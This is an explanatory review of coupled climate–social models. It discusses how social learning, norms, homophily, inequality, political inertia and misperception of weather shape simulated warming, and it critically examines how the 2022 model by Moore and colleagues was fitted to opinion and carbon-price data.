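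The simulations showed the same pattern. Stronger norms held back mitigation for decades, even when rising temperatures strongly justified it, and did little to speed it up once it was common. By then the temperature was so high that the perceived cost of warming outweighed every other term in the equation. The right-hand column of the table suggests that strong norms could still help later, by keeping people from changing back if concern faded after most had changed.

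The finding depends on starting with a small minority and a single norm for the whole world. Real people mostly notice those around them, so a behaviour that 5% of humanity has adopted may be normal in a particular town, where the norm would favour mitigation from the start. Bury and colleagues accept that adding social differences could modify their conclusion.

### Fast learners, slow learners and a dimmer sun

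Bury and colleagues ran the climate part from 1800 to 2014 on historical emissions, then switched on the social part with 5% mitigators. For each comparison they ran the model 100 times, drawing the other parameters at random from set ranges. When they kept the share of mitigators low and constant, the temperature kept rising for at least two centuries. With social learning, warming peaked at 2.2 °C if people learned very fast and at 3.5 °C if they learned on the timescale of a generation, which Bury and colleagues considered more realistic.

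A simplified case shows why the learning rate, κ, matters so much. If there are no norms and mitigating has a constant advantage of 2, the share of mitigators takes about 74 years to grow from 5% to 50% at the lowest κ in the range, 0.02, and about seven years at the highest, 0.2. By the time a slow-learning population reaches 50%, the baseline carbon dioxide emissions from those extra decades are already in the atmosphere.

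However, 2.2 °C is close to the limiting case in which people learn extremely fast and everyone adopts the better option almost at once, as in many economic models. Bury and colleagues calculated that for this approximation to hold, the whole population would have to change its behaviour within about five years, which they thought implausible.

Foresight had a similarly large effect. When people responded only to the current temperature, warming peaked well above 2 °C and varied widely between runs. Compared with the baseline, looking ten years further ahead lowered the peak by 0.6 °C, and looking ten years less far ahead raised it by 1 °C. Emissions take decades to have their full effect on temperature, so people who wait until they feel the warming act too late. *Spatial and Temporal Discounting in a Social-Climate Model*, Cameron's University of Waterloo thesis, also found that more people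 mitigate when they give more weight to the future. This is weak confirmation, since the thesis uses the same kind of social model.

The forecasting rule also makes people sensitive to short-term fluctuations. If temperatures happened to stay level for ten years, the forecast would no longer show a trend, and people would lose much of their motivation to act. Janssen's agents made a similar mistake when a temporary cooling effect misled them.

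In one of the coupled model's oddest results, a weaker sun led to a higher peak temperature, whereas in a climate model with fixed emissions it always means a cooler planet. Warming was slower at first, so people had less reason to change, and the extra emissions more than offset the reduced sunlight. Bury and colleagues concluded that an intervention that helps the physical climate can do harm once people react to it. Here the dampening feedback seen in earlier models is strong enough to reverse the effect of a physical change. The size of this effect depends on how steeply f rises, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact figure.

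### Talk first, subsidies second?

Lowering the net cost of mitigation can also lead people to adopt it sooner. Cutting this cost by 67% increased the share of mitigators in 2060 from 10% to 90%. A cut of that size takes β from the top of its range (1.5) to the bottom (0.5), which lowers the threshold for f by 1.

Bury and colleagues then compared the two kinds of policy by plotting peak temperature against the social learning rate and the cost of mitigation. Starting from the highest temperatures, they looked for the changes that reduced peak temperature fastest. Meeting the temperature target required both faster learning and lower costs. Faster learning helped a great deal when learning was slow but had diminishing returns, whereas the benefit of lower costs was more even. The researchers therefore advised raising the social learning rate first, for example through media coverage and public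 forums, and then cutting costs.

The advice is less firm than it sounds. The steepest direction on a graph depends on the scale of its axes. The model also leaves out the cost of a year of media coverage and of a heat pump subsidy, which a government with a fixed budget would need to know.

The order is also a problem, because κ multiplies the whole bracket in the equation and so speeds up whichever change is already happening. With f at 0.5 and δ at 1, mitigation is declining, and raising κ from 0.05 to 0.2 leaves 0.3% of people mitigating after ten years instead of 2.5%. More conversation therefore helps only once mitigation is already spreading. In the simulations the later gains evidently outweighed any early losses, but a real campaign might end before the gains arrived.

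*Social dynamics can delay or prevent climate tipping points* (2025), which uses a similar social model, supports the emphasis on learning. It reports that faster social learning was the most effective way to avert a climate tipping point. It also shows that, when norms are strong, cutting the cost of mitigation can tip the whole population from no mitigation to full mitigation. The equation shows why cost cuts could appear to have no effect until shortly before they succeed. With δ = 1 and f = 1.5, a very small group of mitigators keeps shrinking when the cost β is 0.6 but grows when it is 0.4.

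### Weak points in the evidence

Bury and colleagues describe the range of social learning rates as empirically plausible in their abstract, but in their methods they write that the social parameters are more speculative than the climate ones and were therefore given wide limits. With the least favourable social settings, mitigation did not spread at all within the simulated period and warming resembled the high-emissions pathway RCP8.5. With the most favourable settings, warming stayed below 2 °C. The model is useful for studying mechanisms, which was the stated aim, but it does little to narrow the range of possible futures because it can produce nearly the whole range of published scenarios.

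The simulated temperatures up to 2014 test only the climate model, because the social part was switched off until then. The 5% starting share of mitigators is also an assumption, although changing it had relatively little effect on peak warming. This may be partly because the threshold hardly depends on the starting share when mitigators are rare. With β and δ both at 1, starting from 1% instead of 5% raises the required f only from 1.90 to 1.98.

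Having only two behaviours seems a more serious simplification, since most people do something between nothing and everything. *When Simple is Enough* (2025) compared a two-opinion model of this type with one that has 100 levels of opinion and found that the simple version tracked the detailed one closely. That comparison does not address how much mitigation reduces a person's emissions. Someone who buys a hybrid car, one of the examples Bury and colleagues give, still burns petrol, but their model sets a mitigator's emissions to zero. If mitigators still emitted even a modest amount, the temperature would probably peak later and higher, or not peak within the simulated period.

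### Rich and poor

Bury and colleagues had also assumed that everyone mixes with everyone else and faces the same costs. *When conflicts get heated, so does the planet* (Menard, Bury and colleagues, 2021) divided the population into a rich and a poor group. People still copy whoever has the higher payoff, but homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, limits how much they learn from the other group. Wisniewski and colleagues restate the equations with a homophily parameter h. People give the other group's behaviour as much weight as their own group's when h is 0, and ignore the other group when h is 1.

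Menard and colleagues also included the poor group's resentment of the rich, which raises the poor group's cost of mitigating when few of the rich mitigate or when the income gap widens. With Wisniewski and colleagues' default values, resentment adds about 0.9 to this cost at the start. The amount rises to 2.5 if the ratio of rich to poor incomes grows by half and no more of the rich start mitigating. It falls to 0.2 if incomes stay the same and half of the rich non-mitigators start mitigating.

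Greater homophily and inequality raised peak warming by up to 0.7 °C. According to the University of Guelph's *When Group Conflicts Heat Up, So Does Earth* (2021), a press release on the study, both groups adopted mitigation more readily when there was no homophily. The poor group never adopted it when resentment was strong. When resentment was weak, the poor group was willing to act because climate change hurts it more, but the rich group lagged behind. The groups diverged most when homophily and resentment were both strong.

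In this model, climate change can drive the groups apart, and their division slows mitigation and adds to warming. This feedback is reinforcing, whereas most earlier work had emphasised the dampening effect of public concern. The size of the feedback remains uncertain. Madhur Anand, who worked on both the 2019 and 2021 models, said in the press release that the model is relatively simple and leaves out some factors that affect climate change. *Implications of regional variations in climate change vulnerability and mitigation behaviour* (Punnavajhala, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) later replaced the two groups with five world regions and used survey data to set parameters.

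In the preprint *Disrespect Others, Respect the Climate?*, Wisniewski, Zdyrski and Fu (2025) dispute that homophily always makes things worse. They joined similar social equations to a model of a forest that can die back as temperatures rise, and assumed that mitigation helps the forest grow. When people perceived a high cost of warming and the poor felt little resentment, mixing between rich and poor helped. Forest cover ended up at about 80% under a wide range of conditions without homophily, but mostly at about 50% with complete homophily. When perceived cost was low and resentment high, mixing did harm because the poor followed the rich into inaction. With complete homophily, the poor organised among themselves, and in one run this kept forest cover at about 45%.

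The threshold for a single population gives a rough idea of why this happens. Suppose 40% of the poor and none of the rich mitigate, and β and δ are both 1. If the poor look only at their own group, mitigation spreads among them once f exceeds 1.2. If they look at the whole population, three quarters of which is poor, they see only 30% mitigating, and f must exceed 1.4. Homophily therefore limits the less active group's influence on the more active one. It also leaves the rich with no mitigators to copy, so the forest in the second case survives but does not fully recover.

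The disagreement comes partly from how the equations weight influence. Without homophily, people in the model of Wisniewski and colleagues give equal weight to the two groups, although only a quarter of the population is rich, so each rich person has three times the influence of a poor person. Wisniewski and colleagues compare this to small countries following global powers. The comparison may be reasonable, but the weighting makes the poor more likely to follow the rich. Their model also measures forest cover rather than global temperature. It shows that the harm from homophily is not a general property of models with two groups that imitate each other, but it doesn't overturn the figure of 0.7 °C.

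Menard and colleagues found that better communication between groups reduced warming under a broad range of social conditions, whereas the benefit of lower mitigation costs depended more on those conditions. The press release suggests more contact between groups, more public discussion of how climate change affects extreme weather, and returning carbon tax revenue in ways that lessen resentment. If Wisniewski and colleagues are right, more contact could backfire where the more influential group prefers to do nothing. The carbon tax raises a different problem, because in these models the modeller sets the tax, and neither the rich nor the poor can vote for it or block it.

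## 2022: public opinion, climate policy and technology modelled together

In the earlier coupled models, people could buy solar panels or copy their neighbours, but they could not change the law. Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022) added a political system between public opinion and emissions in *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*. In their model, the carbon price rises when enough people support climate policy and falls when enough oppose it. They ran the model 100,000 times to the end of the century and sorted the results into five groups, with warming of between 1.8 and 3.6 °C, compared with 3.9 °C without any climate policy.

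The team, which included Beckage and Gross from the 2018 project, began with a four-day workshop to list feedbacks that might matter. They then searched the literature in psychology, economics, sociology, law, political science and engineering for evidence for and against each one.

### Six components and the loops between them

The climate component closely resembles the one in DICE and calculates global temperature from emissions. The cognition component adds random natural variation to that temperature to get the weather people experience, then calculates how strongly they take that weather as evidence for or against climate change.

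The opinion component divides the population into people who support climate policy, oppose it or are neutral. People drift towards the opinions common in their social group. Homophily determines how mixed that group is, and a parameter called persuasive force determines how strongly the group influences them. The adoption component tracks how many people in each opinion group have taken up a single behaviour that stands for all individual climate action. Whether people adopt it depends on its cost, what others do and their own opinion of climate policy.

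The policy component is a single number, an effective carbon price, which acts as a subsidy when negative. The emissions component starts from RCP7, a scenario without climate policy that is less extreme than RCP8.5, and subtracts the effects of the carbon price and of individual action. Individual action reduces emissions only in the year it happens. A carbon price has a longer effect because it changes long-lived equipment such as power stations, though this effect fades over time. This seems more realistic than the 2018 model, in which lasting changes never wore off.

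The carbon price represents policy in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The rest of the world follows the same path of emissions cuts after a delay that varies between runs.

| Feedback | How it works | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Social conformity | People adopt the opinions and behaviour common in their group | Reinforcing |
| Perception of climate change | Warming changes the weather, which can raise support for emissions cuts | Dampening |
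| Political interest | A policy creates groups that lobby for more of it, or provokes groups that lobby against it | Either |
| Credibility-enhancing displays | Supporters who change their own behaviour become more persuasive | Reinforcing |
| Expressive force of law | A new law signals what society approves of, which shifts opinion | Reinforcing |
| Endogenous cost reduction | Wider use makes a technology cheaper, which leads to wider use | Reinforcing |
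| Temperature and emissions | Warming changes how much the economy emits (central estimate: 3.1% less per degree) | Dampening |

Moore and colleagues count eight feedbacks but describe these seven under headings. Social conformity and cost reduction each operate in two parts of the model, so the total depends on the grouping.

Shin, Constantino and colleagues (2025) point out in *Climate change and opinion dynamics models* that the dampening loop through the climate is slow, so faster reinforcing loops, such as social learning and falling costs, may overcome it. Three of the 2022 authors helped write this review.

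The expressive force of law is the least familiar item in the table. People often don't know what others think, so a new law gives them information as well as a penalty. A smoker who learns that parliament has banned smoking in pubs may conclude that most people now disapprove of it. Moore and colleagues cite studies that found this effect after smoking bans, the legalisation of gay marriage and the COVID-19 lockdowns. Their examples don't include a carbon price, which is much less visible in daily life than a ban and may send a weaker signal.

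### What slows a government down

Policy in the model does not simply follow the majority. Status quo bias, the tendency of political institutions to keep things as they are, means that the carbon price changes only when one side has a large enough lead, and then only gradually. A simple rule with invented numbers, which is not the model's own equation, illustrates this:

yearly rise in the carbon price = $0.50 × (supporters − opponents − threshold)

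Supporters and opponents are percentages of the population, and the price stays the same if the supporters' lead is below the threshold. Suppose the lead is 25 points in the first year and grows by 2 points a year. With a threshold of 10, the price reaches $120 after ten years. With the same public opinion but a threshold of 30, the price doesn't change for the first three years and is about $25 after ten.

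Political interest feedback changes the threshold itself. Moore and colleagues give a reinforcing example from Texas, where early policies helped establish a wind industry that then lobbied to keep and extend them. The opposite happens when a small policy change alarms powerful companies and they organise against the next one. In the example with a threshold of 30, suppose every dollar on the carbon price lowers the threshold by half a point. The price then reaches about $40 after ten years instead of $25. If every dollar raises the threshold by half a point, the price reaches only about $16.

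Status quo bias makes a political system slow to introduce a carbon price but also slow to repeal one, so inertia that does harm in the 2020s could protect the policy in the 2050s.

The model's account of politics is still thin. It has no elections or parties, and every supporter counts equally, although in real politics a well-organised minority can often defeat a majority that cares less. Institutions can't be reformed during a run, so a political system that is unresponsive in 2020 is just as unresponsive in 2090, apart from the effect of lobbying. Moore and colleagues accept that letting such parameters change over time could produce more complex behaviour and more uncertainty. Moore later listed politics among the parts of the model that needed more work.

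A different model gives some support for the effect of inertia. *Atmospheric temperature and public support for climate policy* (van den Berghe, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, joined DICE to equations for people who imitate one another and limited how fast climate policy could change. The limit represents technical obstacles as well as institutional inertia. Lowering the limit was one of several changes that delayed climate policy. Support became unanimous in every simulation. Warming stayed within 2 °C if support rose quickly, but was high if support first fell and recovered later.

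### Warm years that feel normal

In the cognition component, people can misread the weather in two ways. One is shifting baselines, in which they compare this year's temperature with a weighted average of the past eight years rather than with the climate of 1900. The 2018 model included similar habituation.

A rough calculation shows how much warming people can miss when they judge each year against recent ones. It assumes that the planet warms by 0.2 °C per decade, that temperatures vary randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.15 °C, and that people compare each year with an equally weighted average of the past eight. That average is only about 0.09 °C below the current trend, so more than a quarter of all years feel cooler than usual. Practically none would feel cooler than a fixed baseline more than 1 °C below the trend.

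With biased assimilation, people give more weight to evidence that fits what they already believe. Supporters of climate policy pay more attention to warm years and opponents to cool ones. If an opponent in the example gives each cool anomaly five times the weight of a warm one, they see the weather on balance as evidence against climate change, even though the planet is warming steadily.

Either bias alone would do less damage. With a fixed baseline, opponents have hardly any cool years to point to. With shifting baselines but no biased assimilation, warm years still outnumber cool ones, so the weather still provides evidence of warming, though much less.

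### Thresholds in three experiments

Moore and colleagues then looked for thresholds by varying two or three parameters at a time and keeping the rest fixed. After informal exploration, they chose fixed values that would show tipping points and thresholds, and they warn that these values are not necessarily the most likely ones.

In one experiment, Moore and colleagues tested whether individual action can change the course of emissions. The direct effect of individual action is small. The COVID-19 lockdowns temporarily cut global carbon dioxide emissions by 9 to 17%, which they treat as a possible upper limit for what behaviour change can achieve. Emissions almost double by 2100 in the no-policy scenario, so even a permanent 17% cut would leave them about two thirds higher than today.

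The indirect effect can be much larger. Moore and colleagues cite research on community ambassadors for solar power, who persuaded more people if they had installed panels themselves. If this effect is strong in the model, and supporters of climate policy are willing to make costly changes, they win over enough others to shift public opinion. Policy then follows, technology gets cheaper, and emissions fall to zero by 2100. If the effect is weak or absent, no amount of individual action leads to major emissions cuts.

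Another experiment combined technology with politics. Many estimates of learning by doing, the fall in cost with each doubling of installed capacity, lie between 2 and 20% for power generation. After five doublings, a technology that gets 20% cheaper each time costs about a third of its original price, while one that gets 5% cheaper still costs 77%. In the model, this process starts only when there is climate policy to increase capacity. Below a certain level of public support there is no policy, so even a very promising technology makes no difference. Above that level, more support leads to faster deployment and larger savings. When status quo bias is higher, policy needs more support to begin and grows more slowly afterwards, and total emissions over the century are higher even when costs fall quickly.

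The last experiment varied how strongly perceived weather affects opinion. With a fixed baseline, even a very small effect made the whole population support climate policy, because the weather changed so much. With shifting baselines and strong biased assimilation, a stronger effect could leave more opponents in 2050 than if people had ignored the weather, because occasional cool years kept confirming the opponents' views. A campaign that encourages people to notice the weather could therefore backfire among people already opposed, if the biases are as strong as in these runs.

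### Five groups of futures

For the main projections, Moore and colleagues narrowed the ranges of some parameters by comparing the model with recent data on public opinion, carbon prices and emissions. They then started each of the 100,000 runs from public opinion and emissions in 2020. They used k-means clustering to sort the runs into five groups, putting runs with similar policy and emissions paths together. The temperatures below are based on each group's average emissions, so individual runs can be warmer or cooler.

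| Group | Share of runs | Warming by 2091–2100 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal path | 48.4% | 2.3 °C | Emissions peak in the early 2030s and reach zero by 2080 |
| Aggressive action | 28.2% | 1.8 °C | Support for policy spreads quickly, technology works well, and emissions reach zero by 2060 |
| Technical challenges | 18.0% | 3.0 °C | Policy follows the modal path, but emissions cuts are difficult and stay expensive |
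| Delayed recognition | 3.6% | 3.1 °C | People don't notice the warming, policy tightens only after 2040, and emissions peak around 2050 |
| Little and late | 1.8% | 3.6 °C | Society is split by opinion, opposition persists, and serious policy starts after 2080 |

Disappointing technology adds about as much warming as decades of political delay. The technical challenges group has the same carbon price as the modal path but ends up 0.7 °C warmer. That is only 0.1 °C cooler than the group in which people are slow to recognise the problem. A model that contained only opinion and policy would not have separated the technical challenges runs from the modal runs.

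The two groups with long policy delays make up just over 5% of the runs and occur only when several unfavourable conditions combine. In the little and late group, homophily, status quo bias and both misperceptions of the weather are high, while persuasive force is low. Supporters and opponents rarely meet, so support takes a long time to grow, and the government is slow to respond when it does.

Behaviour lowers warming far more than it did in the 2018 model, in which average warming was the same with and without the social part. Average warming across the five groups, weighted by their shares, is about 2.3 °C, which is 1.6 °C below the no-policy scenario. Much of the difference between the two models' results probably comes from their structure. Unlike in the 2018 model, norms can change, lasting cuts are possible in every run, and emissions can fall to zero. Emissions can't go below zero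 because the model leaves out technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Moore and colleagues say this is why even the aggressive action group misses the 1.5 °C target of the 2015 Paris Agreement.

### Why individual action rarely tips the system

In *How Politics, Society and Tech Shape the Path of Climate Change*, UC Davis' press release on the study, Moore said that small changes in political responsiveness or public support can sometimes set off a cascade that drastically changes emissions. The experiments with chosen settings show that such cascades are possible, but the one that starts with individual action seems to be rare with more realistic settings.

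Moore and colleagues conclude that the conditions for individual action to tip the model towards zero emissions are uncommon once the model has to agree with past data. The parameters that control individual action mostly do not differ clearly between the hot and cool groups, as they should if such tipping were common. The main exception is the little and late group, where strong social norms discourage people from changing their behaviour.

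They do not trace the reason in detail, but the structure of the model suggests two. First, the data favour low persuasive force, so people change their opinions slowly. A supporter who sets a good example becomes more persuasive than other supporters, but this probably makes little difference if persuasion is weak. Second, in the modal and aggressive action groups, policy brings emissions down to zero anyway, so individual action has little left to change.

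This evidence is indirect, however, because average parameter values can hide rare combinations. Suppose the cascade needs three independent parameters to be in the top fifth of their ranges. This would happen in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of runs, or about 800 out of 100,000, which would hardly change the average of a group of 48,000. Counting the runs in which the cascade occurs, or repeating each run with individual action switched off, would be a more direct test.

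Even so, the result is a warning about tipping points in models, because an experiment that varies two parameters and holds the other 20 at favourable values can show a dramatic threshold that the full set of runs almost never reaches. The thresholds for technology and politics look more relevant, since learning by doing, status quo bias and persuasive force help to separate the five groups. Moore and colleagues also used random forests, which combine many regression trees, to find out which of the 22 parameters best explained the carbon price in 2030 and total emissions up to 2100. Opinion, political responsiveness, perception of the weather and mitigation technology were again important.

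### Are shares of runs probabilities?

That 28% of the runs stay below 2 °C does not necessarily mean the world has a 28% chance of doing so. Moore and colleagues come close to equating the two when they write of a "substantial probability" of meeting the 2 °C target. They have a practical reason, since planners need probabilities that fixed scenarios cannot give. Writing for a wider audience, Moore described warming of between 2 and 3 °C as highly probable and the Paris targets as largely out of reach, which is hard to reconcile with a 28% chance of meeting one of them.

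The shares can more reasonably be read as probabilities than those of the 2018 model, because Moore and colleagues gave more weight to parameter settings that reproduce recent data. But they did this for only 11 of the 22 parameters, and the data only weakly constrain some of those. They drew nearly all the others from uniform distributions, in which every value in a range is equally likely.

The result then depends on where the range ends. Suppose technological progress is disappointing whenever costs fall by less than 4% per doubling. If the modeller draws this figure from a range of 0 to 20%, progress is disappointing in a fifth of the runs. If the range is 0 to 10%, it is disappointing in two fifths. The technical challenges group would probably be much larger with the narrower range, even though nothing about the world has changed.

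Estimates of rare outcomes are especially sensitive to whether parameters are assumed to be independent. Moore and colleagues drew most parameters independently, although they then favoured some combinations over others by comparing them with past data. Two unfavourable conditions that each occur in 10% of runs coincide in 1% of runs if they are independent, but in 10% if they always occur together. Deeply divided societies may well tend to have governments that struggle to act, in which case the 1.8% for the "little and late" group is too low.

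Moore and colleagues support their modal path by comparing it with results from another method. Sognnaes and co-workers estimated in 2021 that current policies or national pledges would lead to fossil-fuel emissions of 30 to 36 Gt of carbon dioxide in 2030 and 23 to 40 Gt in 2050. The modal path gives 38 Gt and 30 Gt, although the pledges were not entered into the model. This makes the modal path more believable, but the match is looser than the "remarkable similarity" that Moore and colleagues see, since the 2030 figure lies above the range. The match also doesn't support the model's estimate of how many runs follow each path, because the modal path would match equally well if it contained 30% of the runs or 70%.

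The projections also leave out much of the uncertainty about the climate, because Moore and colleagues used only one set of climate parameters. When they fed each group's average emissions into MAGICC, a more complete climate model, the central estimates changed by no more than 0.2 °C, so the temperatures in the table do not depend heavily on the choice of climate model. But they accept that uncertainty about climate sensitivity and the carbon cycle could widen the range at both ends.

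A more basic problem is that all 100,000 runs use the same equations. For seven of the social and political mechanisms, including status quo bias, political interest, biased assimilation and the expressive force of law, Moore and colleagues found only qualitative descriptions in the literature and had to choose the functional forms themselves. The spread of results cannot show what would have happened with other forms, and the 2018 experiments had found that the choice of form matters. *Revisiting Public Opinion in the Coupled Climate-Social System*, a conference paper from April 2026, begins to address this by updating the opinion component with the Receive-Accept-Sample model from political science. In that model, people take in some of the political messages around them, accept those that fit their existing outlook, and answer surveys with whatever considerations come to mind. If that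 change moved many runs from one group to another, the published shares would depend as much on the choice of opinion theory as on the state of the world.

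## Fitting the opinion equations to data, and what the data leave undetermined

Quantities such as persuasive force and status quo bias cannot be measured directly, so Moore and colleagues inferred them from their effects. They used hindcasts, which are model runs over past years that modellers compare with what happened. This method works well only if the parameters are identifiable, meaning that the available data can determine their values.

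### Two hindcasts

The first hindcast covered 2013 to 2020 in nine OECD countries: the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom, Australia and Japan. The opinion data came from the Pew Research Center and the carbon prices from the World Bank. Moore and colleagues combined the national data into one opinion series, weighted by population, and one carbon price series, weighted by emissions.

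Each of the model's 20,000 runs started from the 2013 figures and used different values for nine parameters in the cognition, opinion and policy components. The closer a run came to the opinion and prices of 2014 to 2020, the more weight its parameter values received. The projections to 2100 used the more heavily weighted values more often.

The result also depends on what the modellers assumed beforehand. For most of the nine parameters, they treated every value in a range as equally likely. They gave high values of homophily more weight because earlier studies suggested that people mostly associate with those who share their politics, so a high estimate of homophily partly reflects that assumption. They also assumed that shifting baselines probably exist.

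The second hindcast used Sweden, which has had the world's highest carbon price for several decades. Moore and colleagues fed Swedish carbon prices from 1991 to 2005 into the emissions component and ran it 10,000 times, varying two parameters that cap how much a carbon price cuts emissions at first and how long the cut lasts. They then compared the results with the economist Julius Andersson's estimate that carbon pricing had lowered emissions by 12.5% in 2005.

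The Swedish figure alone cannot determine both the size of the initial cuts and how long they last. If Sweden had made a new cut of 3% every year and none had worn off, the cuts would have added up to 42% after 14 years. The figure therefore makes large initial cuts unlikely unless they fade quickly, but it does not show how long cuts last.

| Parameter | What the hindcasts showed |
|---|---|
| Persuasive force | Probably low |
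| Effect of perceived weather on opinion | Probably small |
| Homophily | Slightly high |
| Status quo bias | Some evidence that it exists |
| Rest of the policy component | Little information |
| Initial effect of a carbon price on emissions | Probably small |
| How long that effect lasts | No information |
| 11 others, mostly about individual action | Not fitted; all but one drawn from uniform distributions |

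The data constrained combinations of parameters more tightly than individual parameters. Public opinion changed more slowly than it can in the model, and several things could have slowed it. People may rarely meet anyone who disagrees with them, they may be hard to persuade, or shifting baselines may hide the warming from them. Moore and colleagues found that the model matches the record only if it includes some effect of this kind, but the record doesn't show which one was responsible. The difference matters to campaigners, because bringing opposing groups together might help in the first case, while showing people how this summer compares with the summer of 1900 might work better in the third.

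Feedback makes causes even harder to separate. On UVA Law's *Free Range Podcast* (2022), host Michael Livermore doubted that anyone could measure how much a new law changes attitudes, because the same social trends may produce both the law and the attitudes. Moore agreed this was a problem and said that the effect is zero in some runs. They also discussed *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 US Supreme Court ruling on abortion, as a possible case of a legal change that turned people against it.

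### What the surveys and prices stand for

Pew interviewers asked whether global climate change was a major threat, a minor threat or not a threat. Moore and colleagues counted these answers as support for climate policy, neutrality and opposition, respectively, although the interviewers had not asked about policy. Someone who considers climate change a major threat may still vote against higher petrol prices.

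Treating concern about climate change as support for climate policy could greatly overstate that support. The Pew Research Center's *Many globally are as concerned about climate change as about the spread of infectious diseases* found that a median of 70% of people across 14 countries called climate change a major threat in the summer of 2020. Suppose that another 20% call it a minor threat and 10% no threat. Moore and colleagues' method would count the 70% as supporters of climate policy and the 10% as opponents, a lead of 60 points. If a quarter of the people who see a major threat would oppose a carbon tax, the lead falls to 25 points.

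Actual carbon prices are the same in both cases. With a 60-point lead, explaining why prices are not higher requires a good deal of status quo bias in the model, and with a 25-point lead it requires less. An error in the opinion data can therefore lead to a mistaken conclusion about political institutions.

The carbon prices are also an imperfect proxy. In the model, one effective carbon price represents all climate policy, but the data include only carbon taxes and emissions trading, not fuel taxes, efficiency standards or subsidies for renewables. The early policies that built up the Texan wind industry, one of Moore and colleagues' own examples, would not appear in the series unless those policies put a price on carbon. Moore and colleagues acknowledge the gap and say that data on the implicit carbon prices of the omitted policies are not readily available. The Swedish hindcast has the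 same weakness, and it also assumes that cutting emissions costs as much elsewhere as in Sweden.

Averaging over nine countries causes a further problem, because governments respond to their own voters. If concern rises in France while Canada raises its carbon price, both averages go up, and the fitted model can show opinion driving policy even though neither country's public influenced its own government. Averages can also hide reversals, such as Australia's repeal of its carbon price in 2014, which falls within the hindcast period but appears as only a small change in the nine-country series.

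### How accurate was the fit?

Moore and colleagues tested the fitted model by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each year from 2014 to 2020, they removed that year's data, fitted the parameters to the remaining years, and ran the model 20,000 times to predict the missing year. The average error was US$2.5 for the carbon price and 5.4 percentage points for the share of people who were neutral or opposed.

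They do not compare these errors with those of a simpler forecast, such as one assuming no change. Pew's surveys allow a rough comparison for opinion. According to the Central Tibetan Administration's summary of the results, the median share answering "major threat" across ten countries rose from 55% in 2013 to 76% in 2020, an average of 3 points a year. Courthouse News dates the earlier surveys to 2013, 2016, 2017 and 2018.

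If the rise had been steady, a forecaster who repeated the previous survey's result would have been wrong by 9 points in 2016, 3 in 2017, 3 in 2018 and 6 in 2020. The root mean square of these errors, the measure Moore and colleagues use, is 5.8 points, so on these figures the fitted model is hardly better than assuming no change.

The comparison is approximate because it uses the median of ten countries, whereas Moore and colleagues used a population-weighted average of nine. The real rise was also uneven, since the same summary mentions no noticeable increase since the previous survey. If the 5.4 points are an average over individual runs, the average forecast of all the runs may have been more accurate. But assuming no change is an easy standard to beat. Moore and colleagues predicted 2017 with a model fitted to data from 2018 and 2020 as well as from earlier years. With the same data,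 a straight line between the neighbouring surveys would have been almost exactly right if the rise had been steady.

The carbon price error of $2.5 is harder to judge, because it would be small relative to an average price of $50 but large relative to one of $5. The average was probably low, since the United States is by far the largest emitter of the nine and has no national carbon price.

Cross-validation of this kind tests whether the model can fill a gap in a short record, but the projections run for 80 years. The world warmed only slightly between 2013 and 2020, so the data contain little information about how people would react to 2 or 3 °C of warming, and even less about thresholds that no country had crossed by 2020. Fiddaman's two energy models had shown the same difficulty in 1998, when they behaved identically until a carbon tax was introduced.

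### The 2020s as a test

The years after 2020 are a better test, because Moore and colleagues could not fit the model to them. In the three largest groups of runs, which make up 94.6% of the total, climate policy becomes stricter during the 2020s. In the other two groups it stays weak until 2040 or later.

Some governments have since moved in the opposite direction. Canada ended its carbon charge on consumer fuels in April 2025, after a long political campaign against its cost. In July 2025 the United States cut back the clean-energy tax credits that Congress had passed in 2022. The projections describe an average of many countries over several decades, so these decisions don't refute them. A series of explicit carbon prices would include neither the American tax credits nor the cuts to them, although both were among the decade's most important changes in climate policy.

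The Canadian case is a bigger problem for the model because it involves a feedback the model lacks. Moore said in the 2022 interview that the team had not included the public's negative reaction to rising energy prices, which she could already see at the time. She expected a rapid rise in prices to reduce support for climate policy, and said that adding this effect "would definitely change our results".

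The aggressive action group looks most exposed to a backlash, because its policy tightens fastest. If a backlash depends on how quickly prices rise, some of these runs would probably slow down and join the modal path, and others might lose public support altogether. A proper test would extend the opinion and carbon price series to 2026 and reweight the runs. If average concern had fallen or average prices had stalled, the groups with long delays would gain weight.

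### Different rules, similar curves

Even a perfect record of average opinion would not show why it changed. Concern may have grown between 2013 and 2020 because people persuaded one another, noticed the heat, or saw news coverage, or because younger people replaced older ones in the surveys. The 2022 model includes only the first two causes. If news coverage caused some of the rise, the fitting procedure attributes that part to persuasion or the weather.

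The wider field of opinion modelling has the same problem. Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017), in *Models of Social Influence*, found a large number of models and very few empirical tests. They sorted most of the models into three classes, which differ in what happens when two people talk. Suppose that one person's support for a policy is 40 out of 100 and another's is 70:

- With assimilation, they move closer together, for example to 45 and 65.
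- With similarity bias, people influence each other only if they already roughly agree. If the limit is a gap of 20 points, neither of them moves.
- With repulsion, people who differ a lot move further apart, for example to 35 and 75.

In simple models, assimilation tends to produce consensus, similarity bias produces several separate clusters, and repulsion produces two hostile camps. Real survey results rarely match any of these patterns. When French respondents placed themselves on a left–right scale in 2012, their answers formed a large peak in the centre, with smaller peaks on either side and at the two ends. Flache and colleagues note that each feature is consistent with one of the three rules. The peaks at the ends may also have another cause, such as the appeal of extreme positions in themselves.

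Choosing the wrong rule can lead to the wrong policy. Websites that show people content matching their views bring like-minded users together and keep opponents apart. In some models this increases polarisation, because people who agree keep giving one another new arguments for the same side. In models with repulsion it reduces polarisation, because people who would have driven each other further apart no longer meet. Menard and colleagues and Wisniewski and colleagues also reached different conclusions from each other about contact between rich and poor.

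The 2022 model relies on assimilation within partly separated groups. If repulsion were common, more contact between the groups might strengthen opposition to climate policy in the "little and late" runs, whereas the model would predict weaker opposition. Moore and colleagues' choice of assimilation has some experimental support. Flache and colleagues report that recent experiments had not found consistent repulsion, and that one of them supported only assimilation. But they knew of no research that had measured how much two people must differ before influence stops or turns into repulsion.

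More opinion polls of the usual kind would not settle the matter, because pollsters interview a random sample of people who don't know each other, while influence operates between friends, relatives and colleagues. Influence can also exaggerate other relationships in the data. If graduates mostly talk to other graduates, a small effect of education on political views can grow into a large difference between graduates and everyone else, and a researcher may attribute all of it to education.

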